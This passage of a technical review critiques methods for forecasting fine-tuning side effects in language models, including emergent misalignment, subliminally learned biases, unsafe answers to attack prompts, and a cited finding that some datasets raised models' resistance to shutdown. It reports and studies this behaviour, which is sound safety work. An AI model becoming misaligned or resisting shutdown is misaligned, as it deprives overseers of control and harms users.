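The gap must arise because the scores after insecure-code training had a weaker relationship with these features, or one that a weighted sum could not describe. The baseline errors were almost equal, at 24.1 and 24.0 points, so the gap is not due to the insecure-code scores varying less. Sampling noise cannot explain much of it either, because with 50 independent answers per question, noise accounts for at most about 9 per cent of the variance in scores.

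Incoherent answers may be part of the reason. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small models on three newer datasets. These models' answers were misaligned 40 per cent of the time and coherent 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 per cent for the earlier insecure-code models. Under the judge's instructions, an incoherent answer is not harmful in itself, so a question's score after insecure-code training may depend partly on whether the model still answers it sensibly. The features may contain less information about that than about how harmful the question is.

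Because the inputs are identical, a read-out fitted to the finance scores would also make the same predictions for the insecure-code model. It could be accurate for both only if the two sets of scores were similar. Zhang and colleagues observed that some of the 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment experiments may stay relatively safe in several models trained from the same instruct model, but the patterns differed between models. They don't give the correlation between the finance and insecure-code scores on the 320 harmfulness questions. It could be calculated without any new training, and would show how well one read-out could at best predict both.

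To forecast the effect of a new dataset, the features must include information about that dataset. In a workshop abstract, Zhang and colleagues state that overlap along the training prompts' principal components could explain scores after fine-tuning. Using that overlap would be closer to a forecast made before training, because the components come from the dataset. But the paper's regression tables use only random directions, and its overlap results are about shifts in activations, not scores.

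Overlap between prompts would also not account for the effect of the training answers. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on StackOverflow, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the most down-voted. Training on either dataset caused broad misalignment, but the down-voted answers caused more. Because the prompts are the same, any measure based on training prompts alone would give both datasets the same forecast.

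### Forecasting from the pretrained model's answers

A simpler forecast uses the pretrained model's answers instead of activations. If fine-tuning mostly returns a model to its pretrained behaviour, the fine-tuned model should give its most harmful answers to the same questions as the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues scored the pretrained models' answers and correlated these scores with the fine-tuned models' scores.

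| Questions | Runs | Average correlation | Share of runs with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 original questions | 16 | 0.28 | 0% |
| 1,414 general questions | 5 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 320 harmfulness questions | 7 | 0.30 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.30 explains about 9 per cent of the variance, well below the 22 to 52 per cent that the lasso read-outs explained. This suggests that the activations contain information that does not show up in the pretrained model's answers. However, the two analyses cover different sets of runs. The correlations include both combinations that use the harmfulness questions, but not the one that trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on financial advice and tested it on general questions. Zhang and colleagues also give only averages, so readers can't compare the two methods on the same run.

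The runs behind the averages differ widely. With 1,414 questions, any correlation above about 0.07 is significant at the 1 per cent level. The five runs on general questions averaged 0.30, but two were not significant, so the other three must have averaged about 0.45 or more. A correlation of 0.45 explains about 20 per cent of the variance, close to the figure for the least accurate lasso read-out. With only 24 questions, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the zero in the first row mostly reflects the small number of questions.

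Zhang and colleagues publish the score of every question for one run, a Coder model trained on insecure code and tested on the 24 original questions. The correlation between its scores and the pretrained model's is about −0.1. The pretrained model scored lowest, about 67 and 68, on two versions of a question from someone who has had enough of their husband, but the fine-tuned model scored 98 and 94 on them. On one version of the question about making a quick buck, the pretrained model scored 96 and the fine-tuned model 74.

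Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply restore the pretrained model's behaviour. On the harmfulness questions, pretrained and fine-tuned scores differed significantly in all seven runs under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores tend to differ in one direction.

The comparison is also imperfect because a pretrained model has not been trained to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts in a "Question: ..., Answer:" format, and suggest replacing the pretrained model with one that has had instruction tuning but no safety training. They also propose comparing the fine-tuned scores with those of a pretrained model from another family. If the correlation were just as high, it would probably reflect which questions tend to get harmful answers from any model.

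### What the read-outs may be detecting

The lasso read-outs could also succeed simply by detecting how dangerous a prompt's subject is. A misaligned model's answers to a question about weapons and a question about breakfast are likely to get different harmlessness scores, and the activations for the two questions differ before any fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that activations recorded before the first generated token encode harmful intent. It trains a logistic regression on harmful and benign inputs to estimate the probability that an input will elicit a harmful response. This probe needs no scores from a fine-tuned model, so comparing its outputs with the lasso predictions would show how much of the 0.52 comes from the request alone.

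Predicting the mean is too weak a baseline to show whether activations are necessary, because any read-out that recognises dangerous subjects would beat it. A classifier that sees only the words of the question would be a much harder test, as would predicting each question's score from its score after a different fine-tuning run. Zhang and colleagues report neither, so their results show that activations can predict the scores but not that activations are necessary for doing so.

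The judge's biases may also make the scores easier to predict. Averaging 50 answers reduces random variation in the ratings, but if a judge is consistently harsh about a subject, every answer on it will get a lower rating. A read-out could learn that tendency and predict the scores well without predicting actual harm equally well. Testing the fitted read-out on a second judge's scores for the same answers would help to separate the first judge's bias from actual harm.

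### Layers, training runs and model families

All twelve regressions used layer 64. This choice is partly justified because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's output. But in the overlap experiment, the link between a prompt's starting activation and its later shift was far stronger at layer 32. Layer 32 might therefore predict scores better, although a strong link with activation shifts does not guarantee it. In slides presenting the work, Zhang and colleagues list the use of one layer at a time as a limitation and suggest combining layers.

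The three combinations also make it hard to tell what affects accuracy. The two financial-advice regressions use different models and different questions, so either difference could explain the higher R² on harmfulness questions. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Zhang and colleagues say other families need testing before the conclusions can be generalized.

It is also unknown how much each question's score would change if the same training were repeated. Every regression predicts the results of one finished run, so the intervals for R² reflect only how the questions were divided into folds. If two runs on the same data gave quite different scores to the same questions, no forecast from the starting model could be very accurate for both, and an R² of 0.5 might be close to the limit. If the scores barely changed, there would be much more left to explain.

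Zhang and colleagues may already have the data to find out. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules and scored the resulting models on all 320 harmfulness questions and up to 200 of the general ones. They report average scores for these runs, but not how closely the scores for individual questions agreed between runs.

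## Intervention experiments: adding a dataset's mean activation to the starting model

The lasso read-outs need a finished training run, and their inputs contain no information about the next dataset. Wang and colleagues' method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), avoids both problems. It adds a summary of the dataset to the starting model's activations while the model answers test questions, and uses the altered answers as the forecast.

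### How the forecast is made

The summary is the dataset mean s(D), the average final-token activation, with one vector per layer. While the starting model answers a test question, MDF replaces its activation h_l at each layer *l* with

h_l + α s_l(D),

where α sets the strength of the addition. The weights stay as they are, and the forecaster scores the answers as if the trained model had written them. At α = 0 the answers are simply those of the starting model.

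Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual steering vector is a difference of means. MDF uses only the training data, so nobody has to write examples of the behaviour. The hypothesis is that reading a biased dataset already shifts the model's activations slightly towards the bias, and that a larger α makes the shift visible in the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues measure a bias as the share of responses that mention the favoured thing. For Qwen3-14B, they also count mentions in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so the rate may include responses that consider the panda and then choose another animal.

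### Forecasts for four biased datasets

The biased training data comes from models instructed to love something. For the panda dataset, the model was told to think about pandas all the time and fill every answer with love for them. A model trained on such answers can pick up the preference even when the answers contain no mention of it, an effect known as subliminal learning.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of responses, and the last two are changes from the starting model in percentage points.

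| Dataset | Starting model | After training | MDF forecast | Actual change | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are good. The Reagan forecast of 22 per cent would have been a useful warning, but it was far below the actual 98.4 per cent. MDF forecast that the preference for New York City would grow, but training almost eliminated it.

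These four results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of MDF's predictions as reliable. The forecasts are off by 40.5 points on average, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change and 43.1 for adding 10 points to every starting rate. The actual changes range from −72 to +89 points, while the forecast changes all lie between +7 and +13, so the forecasts contain little information about how large an effect will be.

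The forecasts rank the four changes correctly, from Reagan at the top to New York City at the bottom. But the Reagan and panda forecasts are only 0.2 percentage points apart, and the United Kingdom and New York City forecasts are only 0.4 apart. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 responses per rate. If that is the sample size, the order within each pair depends on only one or two responses.

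The New York City failure shows that the starting model's activations can reflect a dataset accurately and still be a poor guide to the effect of training on it. Wang and colleagues took 200 examples each from the biased and the ordinary data and applied the logit lens, which passes an activation from inside the network through the output layer to see which tokens it favours. Near the start of the texts, "New York City" had about the same probability on both datasets. At later tokens, its probability was increasingly higher on the biased data, in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12b-it. The biased data therefore pushed the activations towards New York City as expected, but training on it still made Qwen3-14B stop naming the city.

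### The choice of α

The answers don't change if α is too small and become nonsense if it is too large. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 for each forecast and kept one result. The rule they used to choose that result determines whether it counts as a forecast.

The paper describes the rule for choosing α in more than one way. In one place it chooses the largest α at which the model still writes coherently while showing as much of the hidden trait as possible. In another it selects the "optimal prediction" from the range. If "optimal" meant closest to the trained model's result, choosing α would require knowing the outcome the procedure is supposed to predict. "Optimal" can't have meant that for the New York City dataset, at least, because α = 0 would have given 75.8 per cent, closer to the trained model's 3.4 than the reported 83.0.

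Choosing the α that brings out the trait most strongly doesn't require knowing the outcome of fine-tuning, but it prevents MDF from forecasting a decrease. The range includes α = 0, which reproduces the starting rate, so the maximum can never be lower than that rate. MDF was therefore bound to get the direction wrong for New York City, and its correct predictions of direction for the other three datasets are less impressive than they look.

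Taking a maximum also tends to pick samples that are high by chance. The highest of eight independent measurements of the same rate is on average 1.4 standard deviations too high. With 500 responses and a true rate of 13.4 per cent, this is about 2 percentage points. This bias is too small to explain forecast increases of 7 to 13 points, but it would matter for a dataset with a small effect.

A strict forecast needs a rule for choosing α that is set before training and uses only the starting model. One option is to raise α in fixed steps and stop at the last value at which, say, 95 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions are coherent. The forecast is then the model's rate at that α, whether higher or lower than at the start. Wang and colleagues report that the best α differs a lot between models and tasks, so a single value would not work for all cases. They also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct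 and Gemma-3-12b-it and conclude that MDF can predict unintended behaviour in those models too, but these results involve the same selection over α.

The search also affects how long MDF takes. On the panda dataset, MDF took 449 seconds, 18 per cent of the 2,519 seconds that LoRA training took. If that time covers only one value of α, trying six values would take 2,694 seconds, longer than the training.

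Computing the mean activation from fewer training examples would take less compute. Wang and colleagues tested sample sizes from 4 to 256. If the examples are independent, averaging 256 of them leaves one-eighth as much noise as averaging 4. A small sample can be enough if every example carries the signal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which predicts changes in a model's values by projecting datasets onto value directions, obtained similar predictions from 1 per cent of the data.

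### How the tables treat small changes

Fine-tuning on any dataset changes these rates slightly. To keep these small changes from obscuring real effects, Wang and colleagues set a threshold. If training changes a rate by less than the threshold, they enter the starting rate in the table. If MDF's forecast differs from the starting rate by less than the threshold, they treat the forecast as unsuccessful and enter 0.

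Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the starting rate is 13.4 per cent. A trained model that reaches 16 per cent appears in the table as 13.4. An MDF forecast of 15 per cent appears as 0, which a reader could mistake for a forecast that the model will never mention pandas.

The rule causes the most trouble for ordinary datasets. If a dataset has no effect and MDF correctly finds none, the table shows a 0 next to the starting rate, and the correct forecast counts as a failure. This makes it hard to work out how often a method raises a false alarm, which a developer who screens data needs to know. The four forecasts above are unaffected, because none is 0 and none of the trained rates equals its starting rate. The smallest change among them is 5.8 points, for the United Kingdom, so the threshold is probably no higher than that.

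### Unsafe answers and the sign of α

In a second set of experiments, on safety, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on two sets of instruction-following examples, 100 that touch on safety topics and 100 that do not. They then gave the model 200 attack prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers, and used a classifier to measure the share of unsafe answers. They also report MDF's results for a range of α, including negative values, which subtract the dataset's mean.

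| Unsafe answers, % | After training | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety topics | 41.85 | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 |
| Without safety topics | 44.85 | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 |

At α = 2, MDF correctly ranks the dataset without safety topics as more damaging, but both forecasts are too high. The forecast increases are 6.5 and 11.35 points, while the actual increases after training were 1.1 and 4.1. The rates are multiples of 0.05%, which would fit 2,000 answers, or ten for each prompt. In that case, sampling alone gives the difference between two rates a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the 1.1-point increase may be noise.

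At α = 3 the unsafe share drops to about 1 per cent or less, but the model has not become safe. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to a collapse in performance, and a model that writes nonsense produces no harmful answers.

Negative values of α provide a control. If the dataset's mean points towards unsafe behaviour, adding it should make answers less safe and subtracting it should make them safer. For the data with safety topics, both raise the share of unsafe answers by about 7 points. This looks like a general disturbance, and the model's refusals may be fragile enough that a shift in either direction breaks some of them.

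The two effects can be separated. Let c(α) be the change in the unsafe share from its value at α = 0. Then

disturbance = (c(α) + c(−α))/2

directed effect = (c(α) − c(−α))/2.

At α = 2, the data with safety topics has a disturbance of 6.9 points and a directed effect of −0.4 points. The data without safety topics has a disturbance of 5.5 points and a directed effect of 5.9 points. The direction of the dataset's mean therefore accounts for about half of the forecast for the data without safety topics, but almost none of the forecast for the data with them.

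The directed effects (−0.4 and +5.9 points) are also closer than the original forecasts to the actual changes (+1.1 and +4.1). Two datasets are too few to show that this correction works in general, and the calculation came after the results were known. But the correction requires only one more run with the sign reversed, and it could forecast a decrease, which the maximum over positive α cannot.

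### Why a plain mean disturbs the model

To see why adding the dataset's mean might cause a general disturbance, write it as *c* + *v*, where *c* is what activations have in common for almost any text and *v* is what sets this dataset apart. Write a test prompt's activation as *c* + *u*. MDF then produces

(c + u) + α(c + v) = (1 + α)c + u + αv.

At α = 2, the common part, *c*, is three times its normal size. Most language models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so the effect of each part depends on its size relative to the whole. If *c* dominates, the prompt-specific part, *u*, shrinks to roughly a third of its usual share. The model then has less information about the question, which could explain both the disturbance at α = 2 and the collapse at α = 3. MDF also adds a vector at every layer, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream.

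Subtracting an ordinary dataset's mean would remove *c*, and the forecaster could then use a larger α before the answers broke down. Wang and colleagues present MDF's lack of contrasting examples as an advantage, but this subtraction requires only ordinary data, not examples of the behaviour. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* similarly warns that, in its own method, a value's direction may include a large generic component that many datasets align with. A positive projection therefore doesn't by itself mean that training will strengthen that value, so the study predicts only how values rank against one another.

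### When a vector can replace a weight update

Even a clean vector can only forecast training correctly if training does something similar to adding a vector. For a single weight matrix W, fine-tuning changes the output for an activation *h* from Wh to

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW h.

The added term, ΔW *h*, depends on *h*, whereas a steering vector is the same for every token. The two agree only if ΔW *h* is roughly constant across tokens.

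A rank-one LoRA update has the form ΔW = v gᵀ, so it adds (g · h)v to the layer's output, where h is the input activation. Every token moves along the same direction *v*, by an amount that depends on how well its activation matches *g*. If *g* lies along the part that the activations have in common, g · h is nearly the same for every token, and LoRA in effect adds a fixed vector. But if g · h is +1 for questions about money and −1 for questions about cooking, no fixed vector can reproduce this update. Adding *v* would match LoRA on the money questions but shift the cooking questions in the opposite direction.

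Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering with weight changes in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately. For small changes, steering its input has much the same form as changing its first weight matrices, but nothing in it corresponds to a change in the last matrix. Steering the residual stream after the whole layer can reproduce more of the effects of weight changes, since the feed-forward part supplied only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of a layer's output in the Llama model they measured. Steering after the whole layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters.

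That result supports intervening in the residual stream, as MDF does, but it gives little evidence about MDF's vector, because Adila and colleagues trained their adjustments on the task and the adjustments vary with the activation. They also prove that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. In their simplest example, a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. For inputs of −1 and 1, the outputs are −1 and 2. Fine-tuning can double F, which gives −1 and 3. Adding 1 to every output gives 0 and 3, and multiplying every output by 1.5 gives −1.5 and 3. Steering acts on the sum, so it can't change F(x) separately from x.

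Adding the difference between the trained and original activations for a given input always reproduces fine-tuning exactly on that input. Adila and Cooper call this difference the oracle in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*. Computing it requires the trained model, so it can't serve as a forecast, but it shows what a forecast would have to match. They found that the oracle vectors for different inputs lie close to a small set of directions. But when they replaced the oracle with the best linear function of the activation, the result matched the fine-tuned model no better than an existing steering method did. Fine-tuning can therefore move activations along the same few directions by amounts that a linear function doesn't predict well.

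### Cases in which training does add a vector

Some fine-tuning has almost the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that learn something from fine-tuning and apply it in unfamiliar settings. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options and then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. They restricted LoRA to one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along a single line. Steering vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both did poorly on the final test.

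But a forecaster may not be able to guess which vector works. In two other tasks, the model had to work out what a code name stood for, such as a city or a mathematical function. An obvious candidate was the average activation for the real name minus the activation for the code name. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this candidate, and vectors trained with different random seeds also differed considerably from each other. The results from Wang, Engels and colleagues therefore support the form of MDF's intervention, but are evidence against assuming that an average of activations gives the right vector.

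Trained vectors have had similar success in research on reasoning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning and found that they account for a large part of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports gains similar to full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA closes the gap in most of the others. It attributes this to steering vectors amplifying abilities the model already has. A preference for pandas probably meets that condition, since the starting model names them in 13.4 per cent of responses.

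The closest evidence for data like the panda and Reagan datasets comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), in which a student model is trained on text written by a teacher with a steering vector added to its activations. The student always acquired the teacher's vector, even when the trait did not appear in its answers. Vectors that worked better when added directly to a model also tended to transfer the trait more strongly. This supports forecasting by steering if the forecaster has the right vector. The paper's vector is a difference of means for the trait, while MDF has only the mean of the resulting data, most of which is unrelated to the trait.

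MDF's mean also leaves out the training errors. A plain mean is sufficient only when these errors are equal or unrelated to the activations. Leaving them out may help explain why MDF forecast almost the same increase for Reagan as for the panda, although training had more than five times the effect for Reagan.

### Knowing which behaviour to test

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes that MDF requires knowing what type of behaviour to test for. Asking the altered model about its favourite animals may reveal a bias about pandas, but not one about Reagan. The comparison with GPT-4o as a reviewer is fair on this point, because GPT-4o was also given a description of the bias to look for and still missed it. In practice, though, a developer often has no particular bias in mind.

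Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, argue that the space of possible side effects is too large to check. They searched automatically for datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, and produced 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. Most of the datasets caused more than one of the eight. In a sample of 64, only eight targeted resistance to shutdown, but 67 per cent made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Testing only for the intended side effect would have missed this. Ye and colleagues think resistance increased because fine-tuning made the small model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down instead of giving a standard refusal.

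A forecaster can reduce the problem by running MDF with a broad set of questions. The vector stays the same, so testing another behaviour requires only sampling and scoring the answers. The risk of false alarms grows with the number of behaviours tested, particularly if the forecaster chooses α separately for each one. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* starts from the data instead. The company says that, given a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, it can predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress and trace them to the examples responsible.

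MDF could also be tested on the 6,575 datasets, which would be a much larger test than one on four biases. It would require fine-tuning on the same dataset more than once, because Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not produce the same side effect when the training was repeated.

### Mixed data

Every example in the four biased datasets is biased, and Wang and colleagues expect a mixture of biased and ordinary examples to be harder for MDF. If only one example in ten carried the signal *v*, MDF would need α = 20 to add as much of *v* as it adds at α = 2 for a uniformly biased dataset. In the safety experiments, Qwen3-14B's answers had already collapsed at α = 3.

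Removing the common part *c* would help, since it probably causes most of the collapse. One could also divide the dataset into groups of similar examples and make a forecast for each, which would keep a small biased group from being averaged out. This would not help if the biased examples look like all the others.

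## Predictions across training runs and training texts

Wang and colleagues tested MDF on four biased datasets, too few to tell whether the method works or its results were due to chance. Researchers who forecast ordinary task performance have collected many more finished runs, over 1,300 in one case. But most of the inputs they use for prediction are not activations, and some come from a short period of training.

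### Probing accuracies as inputs

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used the test accuracy of probes on a model's activations to predict how well the model would do after fine-tuning. At every layer of 25 language models with 12 layers each, they trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the first token's activation to recognise seven properties of a sentence, such as its tense or whether its subject is singular. This gave 7 × 12 = 84 test accuracies per model. Training a probe doesn't change the language model's weights, so all 84 can be measured before fine-tuning.

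They then fine-tuned the models on six classification tasks and, for each task, fitted a linear regression to predict fine-tuned performance from the probing accuracies. Each regression compares different starting models on the same dataset. With the best three of the 84 accuracies as predictors, the cross-validated RMSE was 42 to 81 per cent below the baseline, depending on the task.

The baseline was a regression on the same number of columns of random numbers. This is easier to beat than the mean, because fitting weights to noise adds error. With *n* training models and *p* normally distributed random features, the expected squared error is

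(n − 2)/(n − p − 2)

times that of predicting the mean. In five-fold cross-validation, *n* is 20. For three features the factor is 1.2, which makes the baseline's RMSE about 10 per cent higher than the mean's, so the reductions shrink to between 36 and 79 per cent. For 12 features the factor is 3, and a regression has to cut the baseline's RMSE by 42 per cent just to match the mean. When Zhu and colleagues used all 12 layers of one probing task, the reductions averaged 38 to 43 per cent. Those regressions were, on average, about as good as guessing the mean.

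The three-feature results have a different problem, which is selection bias. Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 sets of three accuracies for each task and reported the set with the largest reduction. With 25 models, the best of that many independent sets of noise would fit about 70 per cent of the variance. The true bias is smaller because the real sets overlap and cross-validation removes part of the advantage, but measuring it would require models not used in the search.

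The 25 models also include only five original pretrained models. The other 20 are copies of these that Zhu and colleagues damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps. Damage probably lowers both probing accuracy and fine-tuned performance, so a regression could predict that performance just by estimating how damaged a copy is.

The predictor could also succeed by recognising the model family. On a task about duplicate questions, RoBERTa and its copies scored above 90 per cent, while most other models scored about 80. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by trying to predict the family from each set of three accuracies. Predictions from the best set were right 8 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for always answering RoBERTa. A result so far below that baseline suggests a fault in the test, so it does little to rule out family recognition. For example,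 if each fold held mostly one family, the classifier would have trained on few examples of the family it was tested on.

### Ranking pretrained models

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The versions differed in their pretraining objective, data mixture or data filtering. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, the task was to predict which version would do better after fine-tuning. The predictions used only scores from before fine-tuning, not activations.

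The usual indicator is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It identified the right model in 33 to 38 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best single indicator, accuracy on questions with supporting documents and five worked examples in the prompt, was right for 70 to 77 per cent of pairs. A classifier that combined five indicators was right for 73 to 75 per cent of pairs of models that were not in its training data.

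Choosing the version with the higher perplexity would have picked the one that did better after fine-tuning in 62 to 67 per cent of pairs, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that their classifier relies on this pattern. Across models of different sizes, however, lower perplexity goes with better results after fine-tuning, so the direction of the relationship depends on which models are compared. A read-out fitted to activations could have the same problem, ranking one set of runs well and another worse than chance.

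The 1,225 pairs come from only 50 models, so they are far from independent. Zeng and colleagues handled this properly by splitting the models into training and test groups before forming pairs. Each test group had 20 models, which form 190 pairs.

### Forecasting which features will shift

The SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, uses the starting model's activations to forecast which subjects the model will get better or worse at when it trains on something else.

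A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Given an activation *z*, it computes

h = max(0, W_e z − b)

ẑ = W_d h + b,

and its training makes ẑ as close to *z* as possible while penalising large entries in *h*. Each entry of *h* is called a feature. Because only a few features are active at once, a single feature often responds to one recognisable concept, such as a kind of mathematical definition. The SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28,672 features and reads the residual stream at layer 25.

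Fine-tuning changes some features much more than others. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained this model on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with worked solutions, the 100 most affected features accounted for a quarter of the total change. STS estimates which features will change most, without training the model. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which can have similar results to fine-tuning.

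The procedure has three steps:

1. Run training questions through the starting model twice, once alone and once after two worked examples from the training data. For each feature, average the squared difference between the two runs, and keep the 100 features with the largest averages.
2. Run questions from another subject through the same model and measure how strongly those 100 features respond. One version of the score, STS_act, adds up their activations. The other, STS_ICL, adds up their squared changes when five worked examples from that subject precede the question.
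3. Predict the largest change in accuracy for the subject with the highest score.

Suppose there are three features, which respond to equations, units of measurement and legal clauses. The worked maths examples change them by 9, 4 and 0.1, and the method keeps the first two. If engineering questions activate those two at 3 and 5, engineering scores 8. If law questions activate them at 0.2 and 0.1, law scores 0.3, so the method predicts that maths training will affect engineering far more than law.

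The first step worked fairly well. Of the 100 features it picked for LIMO, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, but that comparison overstates the method's success because both sets tend to contain features that vary a lot on maths text. Worked examples from an unrelated subject would make a better control. The overlap was much smaller when the method used raw activation entries, across which fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly.

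### What the correlations are computed over

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report Pearson correlations above 0.7 between STS and the change in accuracy. Each data point is one of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and each correlation covers one model trained on one dataset. The correlations therefore measure how well STS ranks subjects within a run, but not whether it distinguishes damaging datasets from harmless ones.

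| Model trained on LIMO | STS_act | STS_ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For Qwen, STS_ICL also had a correlation of 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on conversations about mental health.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, apparently four of each out of 14. A forecaster could not select subjects this way, because the selection depends on the outcome. It also inflates the correlation. If the changes were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.70 across all 14 subjects would rise to about 0.79 in the selected eight. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so several of these results are close to that threshold. The repeated runs behind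 each average vary by only 0.01 to 0.03, but they do not make up for the small number of subjects.

STS predicts the size of a change but not its direction. This matters little in these runs because accuracy fell in almost every subject. On a dataset that improved some subjects and harmed others, a high score could mean either a large gain or a large drop.

The three models also lost accuracy in similar subjects. All three dropped most in engineering, by 9 to 12 per cent. Across the subjects with published values, the sizes of the changes in any two models correlate at 0.71 to 0.77. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama on LIMO could therefore have forecast Qwen's changes about as well as STS_ICL did, without using either model's activations. This alternative needs a finished run on the same data, which STS does not. Still, STS may mostly be picking out engineering, since one extreme value can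 dominate a correlation over a few points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own baselines were much weaker. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.03 for an optimised probe on Qwen's raw activations and 0.08 for a probe on its SAE features. They conclude that probing activations is not enough and that the forecaster has to identify the features that will shift. The evidence for this is thin, because the probes had at most 14 subjects to learn from, whereas the lasso read-outs for alignment scores had hundreds of prompts.

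STS did poorly for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers instead of showing it answers to copy. The features that changed when worked examples were in the prompt overlapped much less with those that training changed. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues substituted the features that training had changed, the correlation became strong again, so the failure was in the first step, predicting which features would change. This makes sense because the model never trains on the worked examples.

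### TuneAhead: many runs and a short trial

Forecasting from one run to another requires a large collection of finished runs. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for *TuneAhead*. Each run combines a dataset with training settings such as the learning rate. Its outcome is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, averaged over three random seeds.

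TuneAhead describes each run with 24 features. Fourteen are static and describe the dataset, including its size, the lengths of its texts, the shares of near-duplicates and unusual examples, and how improbable the text is under a reference model. The other ten are dynamic and come from the first 100 steps of training. They include the initial loss, how fast and smoothly the loss falls, and the size and consistency of the gradients. A gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, uses these features to make the forecast.

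The table gives the results on 370 held-out runs, with errors in percentage points of accuracy.

| Inputs | Training needed first | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after 100 steps, extrapolated | 100 steps | 7.43 | 0.81 |
| Pretrained model's perplexity on the dataset | None | 6.58 | 0.85 |
| 14 static features | None | 3.50 | 0.96 |
| 10 dynamic features | 100 steps | 3.38 | 0.96 |
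| Slope of the early loss | 100 steps | 3.33 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of smaller models (ProxyLM) | Runs on smaller models | 2.11 | 0.98 |
| All 24 features | 100 steps | 1.47 | 0.99 |

Only the two rows with no training count as forecasts made before training. The headline error of 1.47 points depends on the trial run. Without that run, the error is 3.50 points.

A trial run may be less useful than that gap suggests. The static features describe only the dataset, so they are identical for two runs that use the same data with different learning rates. The trial run also reflects the training settings. Adding the learning rate and other settings to the static features might close part of the gap without any training.

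The R² values are high partly because the outcomes vary widely. An RMSE of 6.58 with an R² of 0.85 implies a standard deviation of about 17 points, and 56 per cent of the held-out runs scored below 50 per cent on the exam. Many of these runs had gone badly wrong, and telling a failed run from a good one is easier than ranking good runs. An error of 3.50 points would be much less helpful to a developer whose candidates all score within a few points of each other.

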